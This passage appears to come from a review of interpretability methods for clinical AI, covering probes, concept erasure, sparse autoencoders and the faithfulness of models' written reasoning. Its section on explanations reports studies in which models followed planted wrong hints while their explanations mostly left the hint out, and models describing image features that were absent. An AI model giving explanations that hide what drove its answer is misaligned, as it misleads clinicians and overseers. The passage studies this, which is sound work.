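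A model may encode information without using it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts a property as encoded if it can be decoded from the representation better than chance. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) warns that finding sensitive attributes this way is not enough to conclude that a model uses them as shortcuts. A failed linear probe does not prove that information is absent, because a more flexible probe may still find it, as one did for identity after concept erasure.

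A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addressed this in language research by giving each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and training a second probe on those labels. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the measure of interest is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

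If a probe scores 92% on the real property and 88% on random labels, its selectivity is only 4 points, and most of the 92% could come from the probe memorising labels.

In medicine, a control task for a probe can give each patient a random diagnosis, as in the block shuffle that exposes identity confounding. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy on such a control is pure memorisation. Memorisation doesn't help with patients absent from training, so the control should score at chance on them. Repeating the control then shows how high a probe can score by luck, but a good probe result still doesn't show that the model uses the probed property.

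To test whether a model uses a property it encodes, researchers have to change that property and watch the output. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-ray models and repeated their measurements. Age-related gaps in underdiagnosis shrank, so the encoded information had contributed to them. But erasing it did not make it harder to work out which patients' records had been in the training data, so it had not contributed to that privacy risk.

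Erasing a single direction from a model's representation does not test whether the model needs the information, as the full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states, because the representation may hold the same information elsewhere. According to *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, removing demographic information can also create new bias.

### Hazards that the answer leaves out

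In some language models, a probe can detect a hazard that the model's answer misses. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers caught only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

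Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but there are three problems with that figure. It subtracts a share of hazards from an AUC, which is a different quantity. The keyword search that scored the answers missed some valid warnings, and a better one raised the 45% to 73%. The third problem is the data. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, while the rest were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would have an AUC of about 0.83:

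(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83

The probe did better than that, so it probably detected some hazards too. Reporting its AUC separately for the written cases and the real messages would show how well it detected them.

Basu and colleagues also altered the models' internal states to try to make the models catch the hazards they had missed. The table includes a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its calculations through named medical concepts.

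| Alteration | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: weak shift towards the state seen in correct detections | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: weak shift in a random direction | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: the first shift, ten times stronger | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

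Switching off hazard concepts was no better than switching off random ones, so the concepts' names were a poor guide to what they did. Only the strong shift in Qwen clearly helped, and it left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. Even that result may overstate the benefit, because the researchers calculated the shift from the same cases they tested it on.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested three open models on the 60 triage cases from the ChatGPT Health dispute to find where such information fades. Probes on the case text identified emergencies with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the model had to answer with a letter or in its own words. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. The prompt's format may therefore interfere more with choosing an answer than with reading the case. The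 study leaves open whether clinical information that it did not measure also changes with the format.

A probe can still be useful as a separate alarm, because then it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *CG-Probes* (2026) found that medical urgency could be read from patients' questions along a single direction. When used for triage, this probe missed fewer emergencies than a language model used as a safety filter. The same approach failed for topic sensitivity, so developers have to test each kind of risk separately.

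### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that instead learns to break a representation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to rebuild the representation from them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "pleural effusion".

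In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues applied the method to medical image models. Using only ten features, they recovered up to 87.8% of the full representation's performance. They could also describe features in words and search for images using clinical language. This is good evidence that a few features can hold much of the clinical information, but it doesn't show that the original model's predictions depended on those features. Testing that would require changing the features and measuring the effect on the predictions.

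That step matters because a feature can match a concept well but have little influence on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that removing a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect. In Basu and colleagues' study, 3,695 features were significantly associated with hazards, but fixing the top 20 at their levels in correct detections changed none of the 144 outcomes, even at double strength.

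Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since it had about 1,455 features active for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 77 in the one that *PSF-Med* (2026) used to study MedGemma. An effect of exactly zero can also be a technical artefact. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traced such a result to an intervention that pushed a feature in the wrong direction, so the output stage cut off the effect. The null result is therefore weak evidence that hazard features never matter.

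### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A language model's explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, so a medically correct explanation can still be unfaithful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions.

In one experiment, researchers added a hint to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. With the wrong hint, they chose the suggested option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The software that searched for mentions could have missed subtle ones, but the result still shows that an explanation can leave out the main influence on an answer. A wrong diagnosis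 in a referral letter might sway a model in the same way, and the clinician would read only a list of supporting symptoms.

Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. This result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because sound reasoning often contains more support than it needs. If fever, cough and an X-ray all point to pneumonia, removing any one of them may not change the diagnosis.

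They also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. This compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to begin with. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so more answers became wrong than became right. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

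A written explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but it may still have helped to produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning, and in several settings found that some of it did even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

Sometimes a model's reasoning is better than its decision. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that 3.1% to 9.1% of responses to cancer cases mentioned the correct next step but did not choose it. Microsoft's audit found the opposite problem, with models answering correctly but describing features that were not in the image. Clinicians therefore have to check the explanation and the recommendation separately.

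### What access each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Adding hints, removing reasoning steps or altering images | Only questions and answers |
| Grad-CAM and the random-weights test | Model weights |
| SHAP, in the version Chapagai and colleagues used | Model weights and a set of comparison images |
| Shuffled-label test of a heatmap | Training data and the means to train the model again |
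| Linear probe | The model's representations and labelled cases |
| Sparse autoencoder | Representations of many inputs, plus the ability to alter them to test for an effect |

Zhang and Beheshti point out that vendors don't release the weights of the closed models that dominate clinical use. A hospital that buys one can run only the tests in the first row on its own patients' data, unless the vendor provides further access. Those tests can show that a hint or an irrelevant detail changes the answer, but not where in the model the problem arises.
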